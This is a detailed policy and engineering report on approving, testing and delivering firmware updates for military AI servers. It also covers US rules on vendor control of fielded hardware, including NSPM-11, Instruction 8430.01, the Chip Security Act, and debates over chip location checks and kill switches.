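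| 2. Record the approved baseline | Programme manager | Versions, hashes, settings and accepted flaws | A machine runs firmware that the record omits |
| 3. Receive the release and its notes | Configuration manager | Date, source, hash and notes | A fix is public for weeks before anyone logs it |
| 4. Check signature and contents | Security engineer | Result of each check | A hash obtained by a second route differs |
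| 5. Analyse what changed | Security and system engineers | Each change and the tests it calls for | The vendor cannot explain a changed file |
| 6. Test | Test lead | Results before and after the update | A result falls outside limits set beforehand |
| 7. Approve, defer or reject | Change board | Decision, reasons and review date | The review date passes without a decision |
| 8. Install in stages | Fleet manager | Which machine received which version, and when | Faults cluster in updated machines |
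| 9. Attest the result | Verifier's administrator | A signed result for each machine | A machine still reports the old measurements |
| 10. Keep a way back | Test lead | Old files, old settings and the date of the last rehearsal | The rehearsal fails |

In a small programme one person may hold several of these roles, but whoever installs an update should not be the person who approved it.

Step 1 is harder than it looks because firmware can arrive by several routes. On a Linux server, an ordinary operating system update can install a new GPU driver that contains GPU firmware, or new microcode (the main processor's firmware). The fwupd service can fetch other firmware directly from vendors. Windows Update can deliver start-up code. Staff should point every machine at an internal server that holds only approved files. They can then leave a spare machine running for a week after a vendor release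 and check that its attestation report has not changed.

In step 2, the programme should approve a whole set of versions together. If it separately approved two versions of each of the DGX B300's 21 pieces of firmware, it would permit 2²¹ combinations, or about 2.1 million, which is too many to test. The set should also include the GPU driver, the security settings and the version of the AI model. NIST's CM-2(3) covers keeping earlier baselines, including firmware, so that the owner can return to one.

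Step 4 uses the signature, the SBOM and the build record that came with the release. CM-14, as published by FedRAMP, requires the organisation itself to recognise and approve the certificate behind a firmware signature. If a signature is valid but its certificate is unfamiliar, the process should therefore stop until the vendor explains the certificate.

In step 5, engineers compare the old and new SBOMs, then the firmware images, and ask the vendor about any difference that the release notes leave out. If the vendor encrypts its firmware, comparing the images reveals almost nothing, so engineers rely more on the vendor's answers. They should test each change. For a new temperature threshold, for example, they should run the server hot for a day.

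A programme also has to limit how often it repeats this process. If each of the 21 pieces had four releases a year, testing all 84 releases separately for 14 days each would take 1,176 days. It is more practical to test a bundle of releases every quarter and take only urgent fixes in between.

### Testing the AI model after a firmware update

Firmware controls the clock speeds, power limits and memory repairs that a model's arithmetic depends on, though it rarely does the arithmetic itself. A GPU driver package can also contain new software routines as well as firmware. After an update, a server can therefore pass every hardware test even though its model runs more slowly or gives different answers.

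A firmware update can change how fast a system runs. Intel warned that its 2023 microcode fix for Downfall, a flaw in many of its processors, could slow some workloads by up to 50 per cent. The fix affected instructions that gather scattered data from memory. Some AI programs use these instructions when they run on the main processor.

The clearest public cases of changed answers come from software just above the firmware. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that a faulty configuration on servers with Google's AI chips had caused its Claude models to occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. A separate compiler bug could make a model miss the most likely next word. Anthropic's usual evaluations did not catch the decline users reported, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. A short accuracy test after a firmware update could miss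 a fault for the same reason.

Harmless changes can alter outputs too, because computers round numbers. In a common 16-bit format, numbers just above 2,048 are two apart, so 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. Adding 1 to 2,048 twice therefore gives 2,048, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. A routine that adds the same numbers in a new order can produce slightly different results. NVIDIA promises identical results from its main matrix library only when the same version runs on matching hardware.

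The test lead should keep a fixed set of inputs and run them on the same machine before and after the update. Running them twice on the old firmware first shows how much the outputs vary without the update. Suppose a model that recognises vehicles gets 1,840 of 2,000 images right before the update and 1,828 after it, a drop from 92.0 to 91.4 per cent. Even a drop this small may be a real effect of the update. If 20 images went from right to wrong and only 8 from wrong to right, an imbalance that large would occur about 4 times in 100 had the update made no real difference. The lead should look at those 20 images before approving the release, since they may all show the same kind of vehicle.

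Small numerical changes matter most near a threshold. If the system alerts an operator at a confidence of 0.80 or higher, a shift from 0.801 to 0.799 removes the alert. The test should count changed alerts as well as changed answers.

In speed tests, the slowest results matter more than the average. A drone's camera running at 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each frame. If the slowest 1 per cent of frames take 50 milliseconds instead of 30, the drone misses its deadline about once every three seconds, even though the median is unchanged. The test should run in the real enclosure at the highest temperature the programme allows, because a hot chip slows down.

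Safety behaviour needs its own set of test cases, such as ambulances, people surrendering and images too blurred to identify. The model should handle each as it did before the update, and a single new failure should stop the release until someone explains it. Even if the system passes all 300 cases in a random sample of what it will meet, its true failure rate could still be about 1 per cent.

### Approval, staged installation and the way back

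A change board is responsible for step 7 and should include the programme manager, a security engineer, the test lead and an operators' representative. The discussion of CM-3 in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3* mentions such boards and includes vulnerability fixes among the changes to control. If the board defers or rejects a release, it should add a review date to its record of accepted flaws.

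Installing in stages limits the damage from a fault that testing missed, but a small stage can easily fail to reveal a rare one. If a fault affects 2 per cent of machines, there is an 82 per cent chance that none of the 10 machines in a first stage will have it (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). The fleet manager would need 149 machines for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one affected machine. Choosing varied machines for the early stages helps, with drives from both suppliers, old and new boards, and hot and cold sites. A server and its backup should never be in the same stage.

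The verifier needs the new reference values before the first installation, or it will quarantine every machine that updates correctly. It accepts both the old and new values during the rollout. Its administrator then removes the old values, because otherwise an intruder could reinstall the old firmware and the machine would still pass attestation.

So that it can restore the previous version, the programme stores the old files and settings, does not advance the rollback counters until the last stage is stable, and rehearses the restoration on a spare machine. If an update fails, staff should find out why before trying again. In August 2025 NIST added a control for this, SI-02(07), which covers finding the cause of a failed update and carrying out a plan to correct it.

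### More flaws, and a small share that attackers use

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by 13 November 2026 the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published that year. A different count found 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the 2026 disclosures to searches with AI.

Attackers use very few of these flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) puts the ratio of exploited to published flaws at 1.4 per cent for the first half of the year. Microsoft's monthly releases show the same gap. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) reports that they averaged about 100 advisories before June and reached 1,415 in October. Attackers had already exploited one of the October flaws, according to *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026).

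These figures support slow, careful approval, since a programme that rushed out every fix would spend nearly all its effort on flaws that nobody attacks. But other figures support faster approval. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, more than the 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to find flaws by comparing the fixed version with the old one. If so, the vendor's release helps attackers against anyone who has not installed it. VulnCheck also found that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80.

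The 1.4 per cent is a rough guide for firmware. Many of the flaws attackers exploited in early 2026 were published in earlier years, so the figure is not the chance that a new flaw will be exploited. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number published, partly because more organisations can now register flaws. The rate also varies greatly by product. A third of the exploited flaws were in website software, while Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* puts the rate for the Linux kernel at around 0.02 per cent. Intelligence services may also exploit flaws that never reach a public list.

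### Comparing delays of 3, 14 and 60 days

A calculation can show what the choice of delay depends on. Suppose a vendor publishes 20 flaws and releases the fix the same day, and a force has 200 servers. Every number here except the 1.4 per cent and VulnCheck's timings is an assumption that a programme should replace with its own figure.

- An attacker with a working method has a 1 per cent chance each day of getting into a connected fleet, and a 0.02 per cent chance on a closed network.
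- A break-in costs 200 servers for 30 days, or 6,000 server-days.
- There is a 5 per cent chance that the release has a serious fault, which would cost 200 servers for 3 days, or 600 server-days.
- Tests miss 60 per cent of such faults after 3 days, 20 per cent after 14 days and 10 per cent after 60 days.

VulnCheck's data show when attacks begin. Among exploited flaws, attackers were already using 23.4 per cent by the day of publication and 38.6 per cent by day 31. The median adds a third point, 50 per cent by day 80. Let *F*(*t*) be this share after *t* days, with straight lines between the points. The average time for which an exploited flaw is both open and under attack during a delay of *d* days is then the area under the line:

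*E*(*d*) = ∫₀ᵈ *F*(*t*) d*t*

For 14 days, the share rises from 23.4 to 30.3 per cent. Its average is 26.9 per cent, and 14 times that gives 3.8 days. The expected loss from attack is

20 × 0.014 × *E*(*d*) × daily chance × 6,000

and the expected loss from a faulty update is 0.05 × 600 × the share of faults that tests miss.

| Delay | *E*(*d*), in days | Attack loss, connected | Attack loss, closed | Faulty-update loss | Total, connected | Total, closed |
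|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.7 | 12 | 0.2 | 18 | 30 | 18 |
| 14 days | 3.8 | 63 | 1.3 | 6 | 69 | 7 |
| 60 days | 21.8 | 366 | 7.3 | 3 | 369 | 10 |

All losses are in server-days. The connected fleet loses least when approval takes 3 days, and the closed fleet when it takes 14. Under these assumptions, 3 days is best if the daily chance of a break-in is above about 0.24 per cent, and 60 days is best only if that chance is below about 0.01 per cent. People who argue about fast and slow approval are therefore often disagreeing about how easily an attacker can reach the machines, which a programme can investigate.

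The calculation leaves out a great deal. An intruder who alters a targeting model could do far more harm than 30 days without servers, which is a reason to install updates quickly. The risk of a malicious update from the vendor favours waiting, but only if someone elsewhere discovers the problem in time, and discovery took months with SolarWinds. Better tests help in every case. If automation cut the share of faults missed in 3 days from 60 to 30 per cent, the connected fleet's total would fall from 30 to 21.

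### An emergency route with its own approver

If attackers are already using one of the flaws, its 1.4 per cent chance of mattering no longer applies, and the connected fleet loses 60 server-days for each day of delay. The total loss from that flaw and the risk of a faulty update alone is 198 server-days for a 3-day delay and 846 for a 14-day delay. On the closed network the totals are about 22 and 23, so rushing gains little. The trigger for an emergency should therefore be both known exploitation and a plausible path to the programme's machines.

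CISA uses a similar test for civilian agencies. Its June 2026 directive ranks flaws by exposure to the internet, known exploitation, whether an attacker can automate the attack, and how much control the attacker gains (CISA, 2026). From 7 December 2026, agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four conditions, according to the law firm Wiley Rein (*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, 2026), which calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". Tod Beardsley, who used to lead CISA's response to vulnerabilities, has warned that overly tight deadlines can overwhelm staff and weaken their priorities, according to ExecutiveGov. The directive does not apply to national security systems (CISA, *BOD 26-04*, 2026), so a military programme has to write its own rule.

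That rule could work like this:

1. The duty security officer confirms the trigger and first tries measures that need no new firmware, such as disconnecting the management network.
2. Staff save the logs and attestation reports of exposed machines, because an update can erase traces of an intruder who is already inside.
3. Engineers check the signature and hash, install the release on one spare machine, run a shortened model test, and confirm that the machine restarts and recovers.
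4. A named emergency approver, available at all hours, decides. This could be the authorising official's deputy, but not the vendor or the person who will install the update.
5. The fleet manager updates a few machines, waits some hours and continues.
6. The test lead completes the full tests within 14 days, and the change board then confirms the update, orders changes or reverses it.

Step 2 follows CISA, which in some cases requires agencies to check whether an adversary got in before the patch. If the board has not reviewed the emergency approval by the deadline, the approval should expire and an alarm should go to the programme manager. Otherwise the emergency version will become the baseline by default. The board should count how often people use the emergency route. If one release in five is an emergency, the normal route is probably too slow.

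### What Instruction 8430.01 requires

*Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), the Department of War's Instruction 8430.01, is the Pentagon's newest rule on software, and it favours speed. It took effect on 8 September and calls for testing and security checks to be "continuous activities, not final gates", and for decisions to be made at the lowest practical level. It applies to national security systems but generally exempts software funded from earlier research and prototype budgets until it moves into acquisition or operational use.

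The instruction mentions firmware only in its glossary, under "covered software". This covers any firmware that the department develops, acquires, integrates or operates, so several requirements apply to it. The department's organisations must:

- keep an accurate SBOM for it
- produce it through a secure build process that leaves a verifiable record
- test it against security and resilience requirements, including rollback and recovery

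The department may deploy or keep using a vendor's software only after the vendor agrees to report critical or actively exploited flaws by a deadline that the chief information officer sets.

The rule on build processes is hard to apply to commercial firmware, because the department does not build NVIDIA's code. The sensible reading is that a programme should obtain the vendor's build record, but a supplier could argue that the rule covers only software the department produces itself. The instruction sets no procedure or maximum delay for approving a firmware update, and it names no emergency approver. A programme can adopt the ten steps without conflicting with the instruction, as long as it automates the tests and does not make updates wait for a monthly change board meeting.

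The instruction also requires an organisation to set measurable performance benchmarks for an AI capability, check that the capability meets them before deployment, and monitor them during use. Testing the model before and after each firmware update is a natural way to comply, although the instruction does not link this requirement to firmware updates.

The instruction also promotes reuse of approvals. The department's software factories (shared teams and tools for building software) must share machine-readable evidence such as SBOMs and security scans, and authorising officials are to accept it instead of repeating the assessment. The text covers evidence from factories and platforms, so it is unclear whether an official has to accept another programme's tests of a vendor's firmware.

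Where reuse is allowed, it should cover only evidence about the file itself. Suppose the army and the navy both run the DGX B300. If the army has checked a release's signature, compared its SBOM and searched it for flaws, the navy gains little by repeating those checks. But the army ran its accuracy and heat tests on its own model in an army shelter, so the navy still has to test its own model aboard ship. An ally with the same servers could also reuse the file checks and run its own accuracy and heat tests, if the United States agrees to share the results.

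### Delivery to ships, vehicles and closed networks

An approved release may still take weeks to reach a disconnected machine, partly because links can be slow. A 5-gigabyte package takes about 11 hours over a steady 1-megabit-per-second link and 3.6 days at 128 kilobits per second, and a crew may need the link for other traffic. The programme could send the package on physical media and only its hash over the link, so that the crew can check the file against a hash that arrived separately.

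The media and the maintenance laptop can carry malware into every vehicle they connect to, so the laptop should hold only approved files and pass attestation before each use. Crews should install updates with reliable power and a spare board at hand, and never just before sailing or a mission. Signed attestation results return with the next courier, so headquarters should mark those machines as "sent" and change the entry to "installed" only when the result arrives.

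RFC 9124 describes an attack on machines that have been offline for a long time. Suppose a ship runs version 5, the fleet has moved to version 8, and version 6 has a known flaw. An attacker can offer the ship version 6. The signature is valid, and rollback protection does not stop the update because 6 is higher than 5. An expiry date in the manifest helps if the ship has a reliable clock. The crew can also check each package against a signed list of currently approved versions that arrives separately.

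Machines that have missed several releases need a separate test, because the vendor may have tested the update from version 7 to 8 but never from 5 to 8. Some devices have to install an intermediate version first. A programme with ships at sea for six months should test the largest version jump any of them will make.

### Mixed versions and weapons

Because updates are delivered slowly and installed in stages, a fleet will nearly always run more than one version. The programme should limit this to two approved baselines, the current one and the previous one, and set a date on which the older one expires. Allowing two baselines on both drones and their ground stations gives four combinations to test, while allowing three gives nine.

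Machines running different firmware baselines may also produce different results from the same scene. Two drones watching the same truck could report confidences of 0.81 and 0.79, and if the alert threshold lies between them, only one would raise an alert. Operators should be able to see which baseline each drone runs, and analysts should record it with the results. Otherwise, they may mistake a firmware difference for a change on the ground.

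A weapon may need to be reassessed for safety after an update. The 2023 edition of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires regression tests after changes to confirm that critical safety features still work. The directive does not single out firmware, but an update that changes a model's timing or output in practice changes the weapon.

Repeating every live-fire trial after every update would be slow and expensive, and would leave crews with old firmware. The programme and the safety authority can agree in advance how much testing each kind of change needs. A corrected log message in a drive's firmware might need only the automated tests. A change to the GPU's timing might need a flight trial, and a change to any part that can release a weapon would go through full certification. Designers can make this easier by keeping the AI computer separate from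 the flight and weapon controls, so that most updates cannot affect those controls. The safety authority should classify each change, because the programme office has a deadline to meet.

### After the vendor's support ends

Vendors eventually stop releasing updates. Paulus treats lack of maintenance as a supply chain risk in its own right and notes that in March 2025 Ukrainian fighter jets were at risk of becoming inoperable without American software updates. She recommends that armed forces check regularly whether their products still receive updates. Instruction 8430.01 requires inventories of commercial software to include end-of-support dates. A programme should record this date for each piece of firmware, since a power supply's maker may end support years before NVIDIA does.

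The risk of running unsupported firmware builds up over time. Suppose researchers find 20 flaws a year in a server's firmware, and the army keeps the server for eight years after support ends. The server would then have 160 unfixed flaws. If each flaw has a 1.4 per cent chance of being exploited, independently of the others, there is about a 90 per cent chance that attackers exploit at least one. The real number of flaws could be lower, because fewer people study old products, or higher, because AI makes old code easier to search. Dontje's colleagues at Cisco Talos expect the surge in published flaws to level off once AI has worked through existing code, according to Hinton, but firmware that nobody maintains will still not get fixes.

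*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) mentions that CISA has ordered civilian agencies to deal with unsupported devices at the edge of their networks. In a weapon or a command post, such devices often cannot be replaced immediately. The programme should therefore start preparing at least two years before support ends, while the vendor still answers questions. It can test and store the final release, buy spares that run it, get a price for extended support and ask what the vendor would need to sign one more fix.

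After the vendor stops issuing firmware fixes, the remaining protection comes from outside the firmware. Staff can disconnect the management controller, switch off unused functions, restrict access to the machine and move the most sensitive models to newer hardware. The authorising official should approve continued use for a year at a time, with a list of the known flaws and a funded plan to replace the machine by a set date. If the programme cannot isolate the machine and attackers are already exploiting a flaw that nobody will fix, the official should withdraw the approval.

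## Limiting the vendor's power to disable or change fielded hardware

An approval process lets a programme choose which of the vendor's releases its fleet installs, but the vendor still chooses what to sign, and the hardware will run any validly signed firmware that reaches it. US policy now opposes that arrangement, at least on paper. NSPM-11, the June 2026 White House memorandum on AI in national security, directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to prevent the use of an AI system that US forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

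Almost no AI server on sale meets a literal reading of this standard, because only NVIDIA can sign firmware for its GPUs, and the makers of other parts usually have the same exclusive control over signing theirs.

### What the provision forbids

The provision is ambiguous, because its exception for government approval may apply only to modification. On this stricter reading, a company must not be able to disable the system at all. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) words the rule so that prior approval would also excuse disabling and degrading. If a supplier's licence server can switch off a targeting model, and the government knew this when it signed the contract, the arrangement passes under the fact sheet's wording but fails under the stricter reading of the memorandum. The stricter reading is safer for a weapon or a command post. A force may well want to be able to shut down a captured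 vehicle, but it should hold that command itself.

It is also unclear whether the provision covers a vendor's refusal to sign fixes. A vendor that stops signing them has not disabled or modified anything, and the server keeps working. But after two years of unfixed flaws, the authorising official may have to withdraw the server.

NSPM-11 requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year, which they must report to the White House within 30 days. Because the penalties apply only to what a company does, an agency would have no clear reason to end its contract with a chip maker that held the only signing key for twenty years and never misused it. If a vendor did disable a server, ending its contract would not restart the server and would probably stop the supply of fixes.

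### Whether a contract can remove a capability

Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* reads the provision as a duty to use contract clauses, but the memorandum itself allows "contractual clauses or other means". A supplier that promises not to disable a server still has the key and the ability to use it. The promise does not bind a spy who steals the key, an insider may ignore it, and a court order or a new owner could override it. Because NSPM-11 covers adversaries as well as companies, a supplier's promise cannot satisfy it alone.

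A contract can remove a vendor's capability by requiring a change to the product. For example, a clause might require hardware that rejects any firmware the government has not signed. Once the vendor has delivered that hardware and an inspector has tested it, the protection no longer depends on the vendor's good behaviour.

A vendor can change a fielded device remotely only if the vendor has a signature the device accepts, there is a route to the device, and the device installs the change without any action by its owner. Removing any one of these conditions prevents remote changes. Buyers tend to concentrate on the signature, which is the hardest of the three to remove.

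According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority in a US appeals court ruling accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its AI models was a security risk. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on the military use of its Claude models, and the court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. A federal court in California had earlier found a parallel designation, under a different law, unconstitutional. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that many see NSPM-11's rule on ending contracts as a response to the same dispute. A company that alone can sign a GPU's firmware also keeps influence over the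 GPU after the sale, so the government could make the same argument about hardware.

### Six ways to reduce the vendor's control

| Option | What the vendor loses | What the vendor keeps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner-held keys | Power to change the code those keys cover | Control of all firmware below that code | A signing service, and engineers who can maintain the code |
| Two required signatures | Power to install a change alone | Power to refuse a fix | A signing service, and hardware that checks both signatures |
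| Escrow of source code and a signing key | Power to strand the owner for good | Full control until the release event | Agent's fees, test builds and probably a special production run |
| Local licence and attestation services | Power to stop machines by closing a cloud service | Renewal of licences and revocation data | Servers, staff and a paid agreement |
| Blocked management links | Power to send commands or updates | Any dormant function already in the firmware | No remote diagnosis by the vendor |
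| Second supplier | Power to stop the whole fleet | Control of its own share of the machines | A second baseline to test, and software that runs on both |

Two required signatures protect the owner from an unwanted change, but they also give the vendor a veto. The owner can remove the veto by adding an escrow agent and setting the device to accept firmware if

owner **and** (vendor **or** escrow agent)

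have signed it. The vendor then cannot change the device alone, and the owner can still install a fix if the vendor has gone out of business. A simpler rule that accepts any two of the three signatures would be a mistake, because the vendor and the agent could together overrule the owner.

Vendors have a sound reason to refuse escrow of their ordinary signing key. Every customer's machines accept firmware signed with that key, so a leak from the escrow agent would endanger banks and hospitals as well as the army. A safer design puts a second public key only in the units built for one customer, and the agent holds the matching private key. The vendor then has to build those units as a separate batch, which is realistic for a purpose-built drone computer but much less so for forty standard GPU servers.

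No public price list covers these options, so this is a rough estimate. Assuming three staff at $150,000 a year each and $120,000 of protected signing hardware, a signing service would cost about $4.6 million over ten years, almost all of it for staff. That would add about 6 per cent to the purchase price of 200 servers at $400,000 each, but it exceeds the full price of ten. Small forces should therefore share a signing service with a larger programme or an ally, though they would then have to trust whoever runs it.

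Licences are easier to overlook than keys. NVIDIA's software for sharing a GPU between virtual machines slows down any virtual machine that cannot obtain a licence. Customers can run the licence server on their own premises, which removes the dependence on a daily connection, but the licence files still expire. Suppose 200 servers hold 30-day licences whose expiry dates are spread evenly over the month. If a closed network receives no new licence files for ten days, about 67 servers lose their licences. If the vendor declines to renew, all 200 lose them within a month, without anyone sending a hostile command. A perpetual licence avoids this problem but usually costs more at the start.

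Blocking the management links is the cheapest of the six measures and needs no help from the vendor. It will not stop a function already hidden in signed firmware and set to trigger on a certain date. An inspector can look for such a function by moving a spare machine's clock forward several years, but this test would not work on a chip with its own protected clock.

Buying from two suppliers limits the damage either one can do. White House policy also favours this, and NSPM-11 criticises "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". The protection is weaker if both suppliers' servers use the same management controller software or switches from the same maker. Moving a model from NVIDIA's software to another company's can take months, so the second supplier's machines have to be running the model before any dispute starts.

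An American programme that buys standard NVIDIA servers today can realistically block their connections to NVIDIA, run its own licence and attestation services, and hold its own keys for the operating system's loader and the software above it. NVIDIA would then be unable to reach the machines, but it could still withhold GPU fixes, and the programme would still have to trust the firmware it accepted. This would not satisfy a literal reading of NSPM-11, and the authorising official should record the shortfall as an accepted risk.

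### The Chip Security Act

Congress is meanwhile pushing for more control over chips after they are sold, to stop smuggling. NVIDIA's chief executive told senators on 3 December that he believes computers with the company's chips are being smuggled into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants confidence that exported chips do not end up with the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

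Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with Senator Tom Cotton sponsoring the Senate version (FDD Action (2026) lists the sponsors from both parties). It would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted them illegally. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from July of that year, permits four kinds:

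- periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination
- periodic certifications by a company with its headquarters in the United States, or its subsidiary, that all its chips are accounted for and under its secure control
- location checks in which the chip answers signals from a trusted server
- other mechanisms that the commerce secretary approves

Only the third necessarily involves software or firmware. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March 2026 committee version, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, makes the good point that a smuggler who knows when an audit is due can move the evidence beforehand. Inspections would need to be unannounced, which few armies would accept at a classified site.

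The committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). Leaders in Congress later agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, and the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, and it includes language from the Act (Hindustan Times, 2026, *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions*). The defence bill would introduce new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote on it that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The bill was not yet law at that point, and a buyer should work from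 the enacted definition because the list of mechanisms has changed between drafts.

Under one of its clauses, the Chip Security Act may not be read as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders the chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause does not stop a manufacturer from adding one voluntarily. Supporters insist that the act involves no kill switch, and Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* states that the act "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms, which is a broader claim than the clause it quotes supports.

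Allied armies would have difficulty with location checks on closed networks, because a server with no internet connection cannot respond to them. A foreign defence ministry is also not a company with American headquarters, so the 2025 draft would leave it with audits or another method approved by the commerce secretary. American units should also check the enacted text for a clear exemption, because the requirement covers chips that move "to or within" a foreign country, which could include servers that a brigade takes to Poland.

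### How a signal can locate a chip

The location check works by timing an exchange like the one in attestation. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce and waits for the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives *t* milliseconds after the landmark sent the nonce, the distance *d* in kilometres cannot be more than

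*d* ≤ 100 × *t*

because the signal has to travel both ways. Suppose a customer says its GPUs are in Singapore. If a landmark there gets a reply in 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, no reply could arrive in under 26 milliseconds.

A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. An accomplice's computer placed beside the landmark cannot sign the nonce without the chip's key. The check therefore depends on protecting that key, and the TEE.fail attack broke that protection on server processors.

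*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's CSET, is the most careful public assessment of these methods. It compares them on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. The study favours a central system of timed signals, with physical inspections to follow up on leads, over inventory software and inspections by video or mail. It describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". The system would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but it would not end smuggling, and the study warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

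One shortcoming of location verification is its accuracy, which CSET estimates at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not a commercial data centre from an army base across town, so the check is better at detecting diversion to another country than to a local military user.

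CSET would make one body responsible for knowing where every chip should be, and have a third party, certified by the Commerce Department's export control bureau, run the servers. This is sensible for enforcement, because a chip may change hands several times. But for an allied defence ministry, it would create a record in another country of where its computing power is and when the machines move, which anyone who broke in could use as a list of targets.

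### Industry's public and private positions

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip makers and counts NVIDIA as a member, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor who once designed chips as a physicist, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account that they reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". His account alone would be weak evidence, because the representatives put nothing in writing, NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine, and Foster has a bill to promote.

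NVIDIA's next announcement supports him more than the interview does. On 30 November NVIDIA said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying its products' identity and location. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, though NVIDIA gave no date for the new requirement, according to Voltgrid News. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes it as customer-installed software that uses the GPU's confidential-computing features instead of satellite positioning. Location checks are feasible for connected customers who cooperate. The association's doubts remain reasonable where a smuggler controls the host computer and never installs the tool, and for closed networks.

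Supporters also argue that exporters would gain. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, predicts that if officials could check where chips are, they could approve more sales, and fewer countries would turn to Chinese alternatives. The law would not oblige officials to approve more sales, however. An allied army could benefit if the checks replaced a slower licensing process.

### Firmware that needs permission to run

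A chip that reports its location keeps working even if the location is wrong. Foster plans a bill in the new year that would go further by requiring a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The licence would be verified before the chip could connect. In an earlier version of the idea, chips without a proper export licence would not start at all. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reports Foster's view that much of the tracking technology is already in NVIDIA's chips.

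In their 2025 study of flexHEG, hardware for verifying international AI agreements, Petrie and Aarne explain how such permission could work. The maker could release firmware for existing accelerators that needs occasional authorisation from the maker or a regulator to keep running. Renewal could depend on evidence that the owner had kept to agreed rules. The approach is attractive because firmware could quickly reach machines already in use, whereas Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with purpose-built circuits would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the current ones in leading AI work.

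The firmware route has three weaknesses. An attacker who has the hardware can bypass an unprotected chip's signature check by disturbing its power supply. Outside auditors would find it harder to confirm what the firmware does on a closed commercial chip than on a dedicated open one. The route also requires the chip maker's cooperation.

Several companies make the components around an accelerator, so a change of this kind would not necessarily need the main chip designer's help. Petrie and Aarne write that special versions could replace the network card and the management controller. A military buyer who asks only NVIDIA whether a server can be blocked from running would therefore miss other companies that could block it.

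Petrie and Aarne's full design also includes a safeguard for owners. A device would accept an update only if enough parties from a list set in advance approved it, and outsiders could check the hardware for backdoors. If the owner's approval were required, nobody could later add an authorisation requirement without the owner's consent. They want the added hardware to cost little, and roughly guess that buyers would consider the cost significant at 1 or 2 per cent of the price, or at 5 per cent if regulations required the hardware.

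An operating licence that a company or a foreign intruder could withhold from American forces would directly contradict NSPM-11. The contradiction is less obvious for an allied force, but the danger is greater, because NSPM-11 objects only to disabling done without Washington's approval.

### Kill switches: NVIDIA's denial and China's inquiry

China raised the same concern in the summer of 2025, when its cyber regulator met NVIDIA over what it called serious security issues with the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that unnamed American AI experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in NVIDIA's chips. The regulator based this claim on what the experts had supposedly said, not on a test of the H20. It may have meant remarks such as Foster's, which were about what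 the chips could support.

NVIDIA responded with a public statement titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." The company argued that attackers would eventually find any single point of control built into a chip and could use it themselves. This argument is strong when the chip is in a weapon, and the Supermicro flaws show how attackers can bypass even well-meant checks.

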